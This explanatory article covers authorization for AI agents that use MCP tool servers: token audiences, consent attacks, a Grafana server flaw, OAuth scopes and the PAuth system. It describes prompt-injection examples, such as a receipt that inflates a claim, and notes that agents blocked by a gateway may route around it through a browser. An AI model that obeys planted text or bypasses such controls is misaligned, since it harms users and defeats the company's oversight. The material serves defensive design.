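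In step 3, the caller has chosen the operation and the tool server supplies the authority, so the tool server is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. *Valid, But Never Issued* (Fogel, 2026), a report from the company Pillar Security, calls such a server an "identity broker" for this reason. A tool server inside a company's network can also give its callers access to machines that they can't reach directly.

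Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads of the MCP development kits a month, a fourfold rise within the year. This suggests that a great many companies have tool servers, although it isn't a count of them, because automated builds download the same kit repeatedly.

### The MCP rules on tokens

The current rules are in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the revision of 28 July 2026. They make authorization optional. Tool servers that support it over a network should follow a version of OAuth in which the tool server, not the expenses service behind it, is the resource server that accepts the agent's token:

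1. The agent program calls the tool server without a token. The server refuses and replies with the address of a description of itself.
2. The program reads there which authorization server issues tokens for this tool server.
3. The program sends the manager's browser to that authorization server to log in and agree. The request includes a parameter called `resource`, defined in the standard RFC 8707, which contains the tool server's web address. The program repeats the parameter when it collects the token.
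4. The authorization server issues a token whose audience is that one tool server.
5. On every call, the tool server checks that the token is valid and that its audience is this server. It must reject any other token.

The tool server also must not pass on the agent's token. To call the expenses service, it obtains a separate token from the authorization server that the service trusts.

The audience check depends on several parties. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* says that the `resource` parameter ties a token to a single server only if the authorization server supports the parameter. The agent program must send it even if the authorization server doesn't support it. WorkOS, which sells login software, wrote in September 2026 that many developers still omit both the parameter and the check, but it gave no figures.

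The rules also don't apply to tool servers that run on the user's computer and exchange messages directly with the agent program. These servers take their credentials from the computer's environment variables, which a coding assistant can read by mistake.

Even if a tool server follows every rule, the expenses service may no longer receive the manager's identity. The rules require a separate token for the service, but that token doesn't have to name the manager, so the tool server could call the service from a shared account with rights over everyone's claims. To keep the manager's identity, the company has to add token exchange. The service may then base its decision on the manager and the tool server but not on the agent, as in the payments example. It can still apply stricter rules to everything that arrives through the tool server, as long as only agents use that server.

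### What goes wrong when a server skips the check or forwards a token

Suppose the company runs two tool servers, one for expenses and one for booking meeting rooms. The manager's agent uses both and holds a token for each. Someone breaks into the room-booking server, which nobody guards closely, and copies the token the agent sent there.

If the expenses tool server doesn't check audiences, the thief can present the room-booking token to it. The token has a genuine signature, hasn't expired and names the manager, so the server may submit claims for her. Checking scopes would prevent this only if the two servers use different scope names, and names such as "read" and "write" are common. With the audience check, the thief gains control only of the company's meeting-room bookings.

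Forwarding causes a different problem, because it lets callers bypass the tool server's controls. Suppose the expenses tool server limits each agent to twenty claims an hour, asks the manager to confirm any change to her bank account, and forwards the agent's own token to the expenses service. This works only if the service accepts that token, so the agent program, or anyone who steals the token from it, can call the service directly and avoid both the limit and the confirmation.

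The Model Context Protocol's security guide lists this bypass among the reasons for the ban, along with less reliable logs. In the example, the expenses service would log a request from the manager's agent with no sign that it came through the tool server. In a dispute, the company couldn't tell which calls had gone through the tool server. The service's developers may also assume that the tool server validates the token, while the tool server's developers leave that to the service.

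Separate tokens prevent the agent from calling the expenses service directly, because the service rejects the agent's token and the agent never sees the token that the service accepts. They don't protect against planted text, since the inflated $900 claim from the twelfth receipt would carry the right token at both steps.

### A remembered consent that another client can use

Some tool servers connect agents to products outside the company. Suppose one fetches the manager's statements from her company credit card provider. The provider has its own authorization server, which identifies the tool server by one fixed client ID, whichever agent makes the request. When the manager first connects, the provider asks for her consent, then sets a cookie in her browser so that it doesn't have to ask again.

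The tool server lets new agent programs register themselves without anyone's approval. An outsider can register one and send the manager a link that starts its authorization. When she follows the link, the provider recognises the fixed client ID and the cookie and skips its consent question. The tool server then sends the authorization code to the outsider's program, which exchanges it for a token. The outsider can now read the manager's statements through the tool server.

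The manager gave her consent, but for a different program. The provider can't tell the two programs apart because the tool server presents both under the same client ID.

According to the Model Context Protocol's guide, the attack requires the fixed client ID, self-registration, the remembered consent, and a tool server that doesn't obtain consent itself. The required fix removes the last condition. Before sending the user to the provider, the tool server must get her approval for the particular program and store her answer for that program alone. The consent page must name the program, list the permissions it requests, and show the address that will receive the token. The tool server must also protect the page against request forgery so that an outsider can't submit the approval for her.

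This lets the manager see the attack but does not prevent it. An outsider can give a program a familiar name, so she would have to notice that the address is wrong.

### What the July 2026 revision changed and what it left alone

The largest change, the removal of sessions, has little to do with authorization. Under the previous revision, a tool server could give each client a session ID, which the client then had to send with every later request. The maintainers removed sessions mainly so that any copy of a tool server can answer any request, according to their announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *Breaking MCP at the Identity Layer*, by the identity company SlashID, points out that this also ends the hijacking of protocol sessions.

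A tool server that must store data between calls, such as a half-finished claim, now gives the model an identifier for it, which the model sends back as an ordinary argument. The maintainers consider this better than hidden session data because the model can combine identifiers from several tools. But it also puts the identifier in the same context as text from outsiders, and instructions planted in that text might get the model to reveal the identifier or substitute another. The security guide therefore forbids servers to treat possession of an identifier as proof of who is calling, and recommends that they tie each identifier to the user named in the verified token.

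Several of the authorization changes deal with agents that use many tool servers, each perhaps with its own authorization server. An outsider who controls one authorization server may be able to trick the agent program into sending it a code issued by an honest one. The program must now check that the issuer named in each response is the one it expected. This protection is incomplete because the rules only recommend that authorization servers include their names. If a server omits its name and hasn't announced that it will include it, the program proceeds without the check. The maintainers expect to make the name compulsory in a later revision.

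Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* also lists a rule that programs must not reuse credentials from one authorization server at another, and it deprecates self-registration. A program instead identifies itself by a web address its developer controls, where the authorization server can read a description of the program. Self-registration remains available for older systems, so the consent attack that depends on it remains possible.

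The new revision didn't change the rules that matter most to the expenses service. The June 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) already required the `resource` parameter. In the November revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025), authorization was optional and the tool server was already an OAuth resource server. Tabata judges that the new rules introduce no fundamentally new authorization concepts and mostly clarify how companies should apply familiar ones. If a company's tool servers skip the audience check, upgrading the protocol won't help unless someone also adds the check.

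### Access granted by the company's identity provider

Consent screens suit people who connect their own accounts, but they work badly in companies. In SlashID's example, an employee who needs ten tool servers has to log in and give consent ten times before starting work. The company may not know which agents its employees have connected to which products.

An extension to MCP that became stable in June 2026 replaces the consent screen with a decision by the company's identity provider, the system where employees log in. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes these steps:

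1. The manager logs in to the agent program through the identity provider, and the program keeps the signed record of her login.
2. The program sends this record to the identity provider and asks for access to a particular tool server.
3. The provider checks the company's policy, such as which departments may use the tool server, and issues a short-lived grant.
4. The program takes the grant to the tool server's authorization server, which validates it and issues an access token.
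5. The program calls the tool server with the token.

The IETF draft *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) defines the format of the grant. The grant names both the user and the program, and the authorization server must reject it if any other program presents it. An outsider's program therefore can't use a permission the company gave to the manager's agent.

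At launch, Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension, according to the Model Context Protocol's maintainers. Anthropic had added it to Claude, and tool servers from companies such as Atlassian and Figma accepted it. The maintainers advertise that employees get all their approved tool servers on first login, without any setup. This is convenient, but it gives each agent more tools than most tasks need. The manager's agent would have the expenses tools even when she had only asked it to summarise a web page.

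SlashID, which sells software for detecting misuse of identities, argues that four gaps remain:

- The identity provider sees that it issued a grant, but not what the agent does with the resulting token.
- The grant expires within minutes, while the access token may last a day.
- When one agent passes work to another, the grant doesn't carry over, and the tool server can't learn how the request came about.
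- The extension covers only tool servers that the company has registered. A developer can run another on a laptop, with a password in its settings, without the identity provider ever knowing.

The first gap is real, though it is hard to see how a login system could fill it. *Your IdP authorized the connection, not the action*, Babu's post for the security company SecureAuth, makes the same point and calls this the correct division of labour. The identity provider decides once whether the agent may connect, and something on the path of the calls has to decide whether to allow each one. SecureAuth sells a product for that second job, and SlashID sells one for detection, but the reasoning holds without either product.

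The second gap conflicts with the promise in the extension's own documentation that withdrawing an employee's access takes effect immediately. New grants do stop immediately, but a token the agent already holds keeps working until it expires, unless the tool server checks with the issuer that it is still valid. The day-long lifetime comes from an example by Parecki and colleagues, in which the grant lasts 300 seconds and the access token 86,400. A company doesn't have to copy that example and can set a lifetime of ten minutes for its own expenses tools, but the supplier sets the lifetime for an outside product.

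SlashID is a little too pessimistic about the third gap. The grant has an optional field for the agent acting for the user. But Parecki and colleagues don't specify how an identity provider should fill it in, so two companies can't yet rely on each other's entries.

The fourth is probably the most serious for internal services. If a developer's unregistered tool server holds a password for the expenses service, its calls arrive with a valid credential and nothing to show that an agent made them. Only the service's owners can do much to prevent this, by refusing long-lived passwords.

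### A made-up session ID in Grafana's tool server

Grafana is a widely used program for monitoring a company's systems, and its MCP server lets agents query and change what it holds. In August 2026, Pillar Security reported two flaws, described in Fogel's account, that together let a stranger who could connect to the MCP server reach other systems on its network.

The tool server expected a session ID with each request but checked only its format. Fogel made one up, and the server accepted it, listed its tools and ran them. The server attached its own Grafana credentials to the resulting requests, so the caller didn't need those credentials and never saw them.

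The other flaw, CVE-2026-19516, was in a tool that sends requests to Grafana. The caller could replace Grafana's address with that of any machine the tool server could reach, choose the content of the request and read the reply. In some installations, the caller could reach the internal address where a cloud provider issues credentials. Grafana Labs' *Grafana MCP server-side request forgery via X-Grafana-URL header (grafana_api_request)* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 9.1 out of 10.

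In July, Grafana Labs had disclosed that an outsider could use the same address setting to steal the server's Grafana credentials. Its fix stopped the server from sending the credentials to other addresses but still let callers choose the address.

Grafana's tool server did not authenticate its callers. Grafana told Pillar that it had shipped the server without authentication and regarded adding it as an improvement, not a vulnerability fix. The CVE therefore covers only the choice of address. The server's check of session IDs may still have done harm by leading administrators to think that it turned strangers away. The July revision removed session IDs, so a server without authentication no longer appears to have it.

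Grafana released version 1.1.0 on 10 August, eight days after the reports. It fixes the address flaw and adds a token requirement for callers, which administrators have to switch on. Pillar tested the attack only on its own decoy systems, so the report doesn't show how many companies were exposed. Strangers could attack only the tool servers they could connect to.

The case shows why a private network is not enough to protect the expenses service. If a tool server like this one were on the same network, an outsider could use it to send the service any request, read the answer and try the next claim number, with no language model involved. The service would answer these requests if it trusted anything that could reach it, but would reject them if it required a valid token for its own audience, because the tool server had none to attach.

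### Whether a gateway can keep the services internal

A company with many tool servers can put them behind a gateway, a program that receives every tool call and decides whether to let it through. The expenses service could then stay as it is, because the gateway would handle all the new checks. Traefik Labs, which sells gateways, describes one that inspects each call, checks whether the agent may make it and records the context. An account published by the Agentic AI Foundation describes a company that put the tool servers for its internal agents behind a gateway. The company's stated reason was to offer the servers through a single interface without changing their code.

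A gateway that keeps a history of agents' calls can detect patterns that no single service can, such as an agent reading customer records in one system and posting them to an outside address through another. It can also enforce a company-wide rule, such as a ban on agents approving payments, before every service has implemented it.

The July revision makes part of this easier by requiring each request to carry the tool's name in a header, separate from the message itself, so a gateway can block "change_bank_account" without reading the message. The tool server rejects requests in which the header and the message don't match, so an agent can't get past the gateway by labelling a call falsely. To distinguish a $90 claim from a $900 one, the gateway still has to read the message, unless the tool's developers copy the amount into its own header, which the revision also allows.

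Other rules depend on data that only the expenses service has. To stop the manager from approving her own claim, the gateway would have to check who submitted claim 4,127. It could query the service each time or keep a copy of the records, which would sometimes be out of date. Either way, the company would maintain the same rule in two places.

The larger difficulty is that calls can bypass the gateway. The NHI Management Group, an industry group that deals with the identities of programs, warns that agents often do this when they operate a browser, run commands on a developer's computer or work in automated build jobs. People also ask for direct access for good reasons, such as testing or repairing a system during an outage. Even when nobody intends harm, an agent that is refused will often look for another way to finish its task. If the manager's agent can't change her bank account through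 the gateway, it may open the web application in her logged-in browser and change it there.

If the expenses service leaves all checking to the gateway, nothing checks a call that bypasses the gateway. The company can prevent this by having the service accept requests only from the gateway and the web application, and by requiring both to authenticate. But the service then has to verify its callers' credentials and audiences, which is much of the work the gateway was supposed to save. An agent can still reach the service through the browser, because those requests come from the web application.

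The gateway is also one more deputy, with access to every service behind it. A flaw like Grafana's would matter far more in a gateway than in a server that handles only monitoring data. The NHI Management Group advises that each server behind a gateway still needs its own validation and narrowly scoped credentials. It accepts lighter controls for internal servers that can't reach anything sensitive, but notes that temporary servers tend to become permanent and gain more access over time.

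A gateway is best suited to enforcing rules about agents, with the rules about users and claims left in the service. It can also temporarily protect an old service that nobody can safely change this year. The owners could allow connections only from the gateway and the web application, and limit agents to "read claims" and "submit claim" until the service itself can check who may approve what.

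## What OAuth scopes can and cannot limit

A limit such as "read claims" or "submit claims" is usually an OAuth scope, a named permission attached to an access token. Scopes are the main tool a service's owners already have for giving an agent fewer rights than its user has.

### From a name to a decision

The OAuth standard, as corrected by the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2021), defines the scope value as a "space-delimited list of case-sensitive strings". According to Datacadamia, a reference site for developers, the authorization server defines the strings, their order makes no difference, and each one adds to the access requested. The standard does not define what each string permits, so the company decides whether "submit_claims" covers other people's claims.

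For the expenses service, scopes would work like this:

1. The service's owners choose the names and decide which operations require which scope.
2. The agent program asks the authorization server for "read_claims submit_claims".
3. The server shows the manager a short description of each scope, and she agrees or declines. The server can also grant less than the agent requested.
4. The server issues a token that lists the granted scopes, and the service checks the list on each call.

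*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives typical code for the last check. The code decodes the token, splits the scope string at the spaces, and rejects the call if the required scope is missing, but it doesn't check the call's arguments. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, argues that the software used to build agents has a similar flaw, because common defaults treat giving an agent a tool as authorizing what it does with that tool.

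### Paying $100 to Bob

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang et al., 2026) uses a bank payment to show what a scope check misses. A customer asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The bank has a scope called "transfer", so it can only ask her whether the agent may make transfers. If she agrees, the agent can also send $5,000 to a stranger, or $100 to Bob every minute until the token expires. The bank never learns which amount and payee she had in mind. In the paper's simulations, the scope check accepted every call with a changed amount or recipient, because the scope doesn't specify either.

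The bank could define finer scopes, each for one operation, one payee and one range of amounts. Suppose it offers three operations (make, schedule and cancel a payment), the customer has 200 payees, and the bank divides amounts up to $1,000 into ten bands:

3 × 200 × 10 = 6,000 scopes

Every new payee adds 30 more scopes. Even so, the scope for paying Bob up to $100 also allows a payment of $37, and the agent can use it repeatedly. To fix the amount to the cent, the bank would need to replace the ten payment ranges with 100,000 exact amounts, which would require 60 million scopes for one customer.

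None of these scopes means "pay Bob a quarter of my balance". That is $100 if the balance is $400, but $90 if a bill reduces it to $360 before the payment, and nobody knows which it will be when the customer grants the scope. A scope can be any string, so the bank could define one that means a quarter of the balance, but it would then need others for a third of the balance, half of what is left after rent, and so on. If the balance were at a different bank, the paying bank would also need a trustworthy way to get the figure.

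### Narrower scopes and shorter tokens

Simple scopes, such as separate read and write scopes, still work well whenever the harmful action is a different operation from the one the task needs, as with the change to the manager's bank account.

Scopes can also limit whose data an agent reaches. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in Microsoft 365. The scope User.Read lets an application read the logged-in user's profile, while User.Read.All lets it read everyone's. Other scopes cover a single team or chat, so someone who owns two teams can give an application access to only one of them.

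Someone has to find the smallest set of scopes that is enough for a task, but sometimes there is no single smallest set. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) compares sets by the operations they allow, and counts one as smaller than another only if the other allows everything it does and more. For reading information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, either of two scopes is enough. One allows 286 operations across 10 services, including changing BigQuery data. The other is Google's read-only scope, which allows 565 operations across 27 services. Neither allows everything the other does, so the better choice depends on whether the company is more worried about damage or leaks.

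Xu found no single smallest set of permissions for about 30 to 33 per cent of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, and for 3.2 per cent of tasks in Google's services. The tasks came from the companies' published permission tables, so these figures don't show how often working agents run into the problem. Microsoft gives almost every permission a level from 1 to 4, but these ratings often don't settle the choice. In one pair, both permissions have level 4, though one reaches 355 endpoints and the other 11.

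Short token lifetimes limit a different risk, the misuse of a token by a thief or a faulty program. They do little against planted text, because an agent can file twelve claims and make one harmful call within seconds. A token also expires at a set time, whether or not the task is finished. According to Surapani and colleagues, a scope such as "files.read" doesn't encode expiry at the end of a task, the task's purpose, the permitted recipients, the relevant documents or the number of calls.

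### Asking for a wider scope when the task needs it

Under step-up authorization, an agent starts with few scopes and asks for more when it needs them. Xu notes that the Model Context Protocol recommends this. The manager's agent could start with "read_claims" and request "submit_claims" only when it was ready to file.

An agent that requests scopes one step at a time may end up with more than if it had planned the whole task in advance. Xu tested this on 23,448 workflows generated from Google's tables. Requesting scopes step by step produced the smallest possible set in 98.8 to 99.5 per cent of them, so companies that start an agent with few scopes and add more as needed will rarely grant more than necessary.

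A request for a wider scope can also expose an attack. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for limiting agents' permissions and gives the example of a user who asks an agent with read-only access to a mailbox to answer an email about an event. The email contains an instruction to delete the message after replying, so the agent's revised plan needs permission to send and delete messages. The user sees the request and can refuse it.

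She might also agree to it, since she wants a reply sent. If she had already granted full access for an earlier task, she would see no request. *MCP-38* (2026), a list of threats to MCP systems, warns that permissions tend to accumulate, because new features request more scopes and nobody removes the old ones when a feature is dropped. MiniScope counters this by discarding a session's permissions when the session ends, unless the user has chosen "Always allow".

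Frequent permission prompts also tire users. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use and found that users would have to confirm between 18 and 60 per cent of their requests, depending on how cautious they were. Approving each operation separately would require more confirmations, but even this many would probably lead many people to choose "Always allow".

### Rich Authorization Requests

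OAuth has an extension for cases like the payment to Bob. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), let the agent program send a structured description of the transaction:

```json
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "actions": ["initiate"],
  "instructedAmount": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "100.00" },
  "creditorName": "Bob",
  "creditorAccount": { "number": "55512345" }
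}
```

The authorization server rejects the description if a required field is missing or an unknown one is present. Otherwise, it shows the payment to the customer and asks for her consent. If she agrees, the server makes the approved details available to the bank's payment service, usually inside the token. The service enforces them, so a call for $1,000 or for any other payee fails.

Each company must define its own transaction types, decide how to display them, and program its services to enforce them. Lodderstedt and colleagues provide no standard way to tell whether one request covers more than another, because that depends on what the fields mean in each service. They define common fields for actions, locations and kinds of data, but none for limiting the number of uses. Unless the bank adds such a limit, the agent may be able to pay Bob $100 several times.

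When the common fields of a request list several actions and several kinds of data, the request covers every combination of them, which designers can overlook. If the manager's agent asks to "read" and "approve" both "own claims" and "team claims", the request includes approval of her own claims. To avoid this, the agent program has to send two descriptions, one for reading both kinds of claim and one for approving only the team's.

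The extension could work well for the twelve receipts. The agent first reads them without any right to submit claims. It then asks for authorization to submit twelve specific claims, which is possible because a request may contain several descriptions of the same type. The manager sees all twelve amounts on one screen, and the token covers only those she approved. If text in the twelfth receipt had raised its amount from $90 to $900, she would have a chance to notice the false figure before the service recorded the claim.

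Sharma and colleagues object that with this extension every call still needs its own permission, so users end up confirming each step. That overstates the problem for the receipts, where one approval covers twelve calls, but it is fairer for tasks in which each step depends on the result of the last, because users can't approve values that don't exist yet. In Sharma and colleagues' benchmark, 44 of 100 tasks need at least three tool calls and 26 need at least five. For "a quarter of my balance", the agent could look up the balance, work out $100 and request consent for that amount. But the authorization server couldn't verify that $100 was a quarter of the balance, so the customer would have to check the arithmetic herself.

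Step-up can also work with transaction details. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), an individual draft by an engineer at Raiffeisen Bank International, proposes that a service refuse a call whose token lacks the necessary details and reply with a description of what it requires. The agent program sends the description to the authorization server, the user consents, and the program retries with the new token. An agent would then not need to know each service's transaction types in advance. The user would still have to judge whether she wanted the payment, because the service can't detect whether planted text prompted the call.

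### Scopes that are harmless apart

An agent can combine scopes that a user granted one at a time. A scope for reading a mailbox supplies two parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta", access to private data and exposure to text written by outsiders. Adding "send email", which sounds unremarkable on a consent screen, supplies the third, a way to send information out. *MCP-38* says that an attacker who manipulates an agent gains the combined capabilities of all its tools.

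*Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a kind of scope that also lists forbidden combinations. It has four parts, *S* = (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*), where *R* is the set of permitted resources, *A* the permitted types of action, *D* the permitted classes of data, and *X* the pairs of actions that the agent may not combine. When one agent passes work to another, the two scopes combine like this:

*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

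When one agent works for another, the new scope permits only what both agents' scopes permit and forbids every pair of actions that either scope forbids. Suppose the manager's agent may not both read staff records and send email, and the second agent may not both read a mailbox and post publicly. While the second agent works for the first, both bans apply to it, and it can't remove either.

The hard part is deciding which pairs of actions are dangerous. Thirty types of action make 435 possible pairs. If "send email" covers messages to colleagues as well as strangers, a ban on combining it with reading the mailbox also stops the agent from answering email. Splitting every action into an internal and an external version makes the bans more precise but raises the number of pairs to 1,770.

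Enforcing a ban also requires a record of what the agent has already done across services, which a gateway can keep but no single service can. According to Zhou and Zhang, the guarantee in *Bounded Agents* holds only if the system decides on calls one at a time. Otherwise the agent could start two actions at once, and the system might approve each before recording the other.

### Choosing scopes from the task

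Even when scopes are precise, someone has to decide which ones a task needs. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) specifies the permitted actions and resources for every test task in advance, and the service checks each call against them. That is practical for an experiment, but a manager who types "file these receipts" won't write such a list. South and colleagues suggest translating plain-language limits into structured permissions that people can review and audit. Several research groups have tried to automate the selection of scopes.

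*Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-ScopeMatching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) describes an authorization server that uses a language model to judge whether each scope an agent asks for suits the user's original request. A trusted program between the user and the agent records that request and forwards it to the server. The model's comparison doesn't include text that the agent reads later, such as a receipt.

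To test this, the researchers took the tools of 12 public MCP servers and had GPT-4o write tasks that needed one, two or three of them. They then simulated requests for the right tools and for wrong ones, most of which came from the same server as the right tool. GPT-4o also served as the judge:

| Tools the task needs | Accuracy | Share of needed tools approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
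| 2 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

The judge made most of its additional mistakes by refusing tools the task needed. One refusal can stop a task, and when El Helou and colleagues combined the judge's decisions for each three-tool task, the wrongful refusal rate reached 78 per cent. The wording of tasks also mattered, as the judge approved 86 per cent of the needed tools, even for tasks that needed three, on a public dataset whose tasks more often spelled out each action.

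GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would probably do better. But the researchers chose the wrong tools at random, while an attacker would ask for tools that look plausible. A company that tried this would have to decide what happens after a refusal. A wrongful refusal only briefly delays the task if the agent can then ask the user, but otherwise the task fails.

MiniScope avoids asking a model at all. The agent submits a plan of the calls it intends to make, and a solver picks scopes from the services' published documentation. For each scope *s*, let *x*ₛ be 1 if the solver selects it and 0 if not. The solver minimises

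Σ cost(*s*) · *x*ₛ

on the condition that at least one selected scope covers each planned call. The cost of a scope is based on how many operations it allows. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always give the best result, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations have several alternative scopes that don't simply contain one another.

Zhu and colleagues compared the solver with language models choosing scopes for the same plans across ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. Proprietary models matched the solver's answer for 70 to 83 per cent of requests, and open models for 20 to 34 per cent. The models' mistakes included choosing more permissions than the task needed and choosing too few. The solver and its checks added only 1 to 6 per cent to running time.

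How well MiniScope limits access depends on how it scores scopes. For the BigQuery task, a solver that minimizes the number of operations would pick the scope with 286 operations, some of which can change data, over the larger read-only one. The solver also doesn't check whether the plan is what the user wanted. MiniScope treats the agent as untrusted and relies on the user to refuse a plan that needs too much access. It also ignores the arguments of a call, so once the customer has granted "transfer", it allows a transfer even if the amount or payee has been changed. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest restricting permissions to specific recipients as a possible extension, but they worry that users would stop reading the requests.

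Newer models seem better at choosing scopes when given a list of options. Xu gave six frontier models 1,708 choices between sets of scopes that were each enough for the task. In 99 per cent of them, the models picked a set that contained no smaller sufficient set. But in 22.1 per cent of cases, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's risk measures, which included the number of write operations and the number of services reached. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trains a model to give its helper agents narrower access. In its case study, on a disputed land boundary, the trained model restricted the tools and files each helper could use and still completed the task.

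### How much excess permission agents hold

Few measurements cover agents in actual use. Zhu and colleagues examined nine connectors, the components that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services. They compared the number of operations that each connector's requested scopes allowed with the number allowed by the smallest scopes that would support its features:

| Service | ChatGPT: requested | ChatGPT: needed | Claude: requested | Claude: needed |
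|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 50 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Google Calendar | 12 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Google file storage | 27 | 27 | 45 | 27 |
| Notion | 32 | 13 | 32 | 29 |
| Dropbox | 44 | 25 | – | – |

Six of the nine connectors requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's connectors for Gmail and Google Calendar were advertised only for reading emails and events, but they also requested permission to change and delete them. The comparison allows for all of a connector's features. Most tasks use only some of them, so the excess for a single task would usually be larger. These figures are from December 2025, and the companies may have changed the connectors since.

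Evidence on other software suggests that requesting unnecessary permissions is a habit older than agents. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) cites a study by Dimova and colleagues, who found that 18.5 per cent of OAuth deployments on the web request unnecessary scopes. Longo and colleagues looked at more than 8,000 applications for Microsoft 365, but only 1,069 made both a description and their permissions available. Many of those requested access to a whole organisation's data without an obvious reason. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, describes the usual arrangement for agents inside companies as a fixed set of credentials that covers every tool a role might need. That description fits the other findings, but it is not based on a count.

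### Whether OAuth is enough

One side of the dispute holds that companies need to apply OAuth properly, not replace it. *Position*, the conference version of South and colleagues' proposal, builds on established web infrastructure so that it works with existing systems immediately. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues also proposes no new protocol. On this view, scopes were always meant to be one of several controls. They cap what an application may do, while the service applies its own rules, such as a $500 limit per payment or a list of approved payees, and transaction details cover the riskiest operations. The connector figures support this side, because the connectors' developers could have chosen narrower existing scopes and a new protocol wouldn't have made them do so.

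Sharma and colleagues hold that the mismatch is structural. A $500 limit doesn't mean that an agent may pay $499 when the user said $100. Even a clear instruction like "transfer exactly $100 to Bob" requires the full "transfer" scope, so they don't attribute the problem to vague instructions. *Overlaying Governance* raises a related objection, that a token's contents are fixed once the server issues it, while agents come up with actions that nobody listed beforehand. It proposes checking authority at each call and limiting resources instead of actions, such as letting an agent edit proposals but not budgets. Sharma and colleagues would go further and have each service work out from the user's request which calls to expect.

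The structural argument is right about scopes, because no list of names can describe a payment whose amount depends on something the agent has yet to find out. It is less convincing against OAuth as a whole, which includes Rich Authorization Requests. These can specify the exact payment once someone knows the details, but the user still has to approve them. The two sides therefore differ mainly on how often a company can ask its users for approval and how much harm it will accept within the limits it sets.

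For the expenses service, the answer depends on how the manager uses her agent. If she files twelve receipts from her desk, she can review the amounts herself, and existing standards are enough. If the agent files receipts overnight as they arrive, nobody is there to approve the amounts. The company then has to accept whatever the agent submits below some ceiling, hold the claims until morning, or find a check that doesn't require her approval.

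## Checking each operation against the user's task

If the expenses service had the manager's original request to her agent, it could compare each call with that request and prompt her only about calls that don't fit. Sharma and colleagues propose a system called PAuth that works this way. They built it for requests such as paying a quarter of a balance, which scopes can't express.

### How PAuth checks a payment

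Suppose a user has a Citi credit card and a Chase bank account. She tells her agent that if she owes more than $1,000 on the card, it should pay a quarter of the balance from the bank account. With PAuth, this happens:

1. The user signs the text of her request, so the agent can't alter it. Both banks receive the signed text and descriptions of the available tools.
2. A language model at each bank translates the request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. The bank never runs this program.
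3. Ordinary code at Chase picks out the parts of the program that the transfer depends on and drops the rest. The result, called a slice, describes the transfer that Chase should expect.
4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi expects this call, so it replies "$1,200" and adds a signed statement, called an envelope, that its balance operation returned this figure for her card.
5. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 to Citi and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, confirms that $1,200 is more than $1,000, calculates that a quarter of it is $300, and makes the transfer.

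In simplified form, Chase's slice looks like this:

```
let balance = Citi.getBalance(my_card)
assert balance > 1000
Chase.transfer(my_account, my_card, balance / 4)
```

If planted text leads the agent to request $301, or to name another recipient, the call doesn't match the slice, and Chase asks the user whether she wants that transfer. Without the envelope, the agent could defeat the check by telling Chase that the balance was $4,000, which would make $1,000 the expected amount.

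PAuth can also determine a recipient whom the user hasn't named. In another example, a user asks to refund $10 to a friend who has just sent it. The bank finds the sender in its own signed list of recent payments, so planted text can't redirect the refund. However, the slice takes the first incoming payment of exactly $10 on that list, so it could pick the wrong person if someone else had recently sent the same amount.

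### The AuthBench results

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on their benchmark, AuthBench, which has 100 harmless tasks and 634 calls that depart from them. Most of the tasks come from AgentDojo, a common test environment where agents do simulated banking, travel, chat and office work. The 634 calls changed an amount or recipient, used a tool the task didn't need, or skipped a condition such as a spending limit. PAuth accepted all 100 tasks and blocked all 634 calls.

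"Blocked" here means the service asks the user. PAuth never refuses a call without asking her, so the protection depends on her answering correctly.

With AgentDojo's original wording, PAuth accepted only 71 of the 100 harmless tasks. The other 29 left out a detail or referred to information elsewhere. One was a request to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels", which the researchers rewrote to name the colleague and the channels. They suggest that in practice the agent should fill in such details before submitting the task, highlight them, and ask the user to confirm the new text.

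This limits what PAuth can do for the twelve receipts. If the manager writes "file the receipts in my mailbox", a language model has to read each amount from a document. PAuth treats such values as unpredictable, so the expenses service would ask her about all twelve claims. The agent could instead read the receipts first and put the twelve amounts into the task text. But if malicious text in the twelfth receipt makes the agent write $900 instead of $90, and she signs without noticing, the service will treat a $900 claim as part of her task.

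PAuth would work better if the amounts came from another service's records. The manager could request claims for the twelve payments on her company card last week, and the card provider could sign each amount. The expenses service could then check all twelve claims without asking her. A standing instruction to file payments as they arrive would be harder to handle, because the restricted Python has no open-ended loops.

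### What PAuth assumes, and what services learn

PAuth assumes that the user's request has only one reasonable meaning and that she reviews the text carefully before signing it. Each service must have a language model that translates the request correctly and must report its own data truthfully. If Citi gave a false balance, Chase would calculate the wrong payment.

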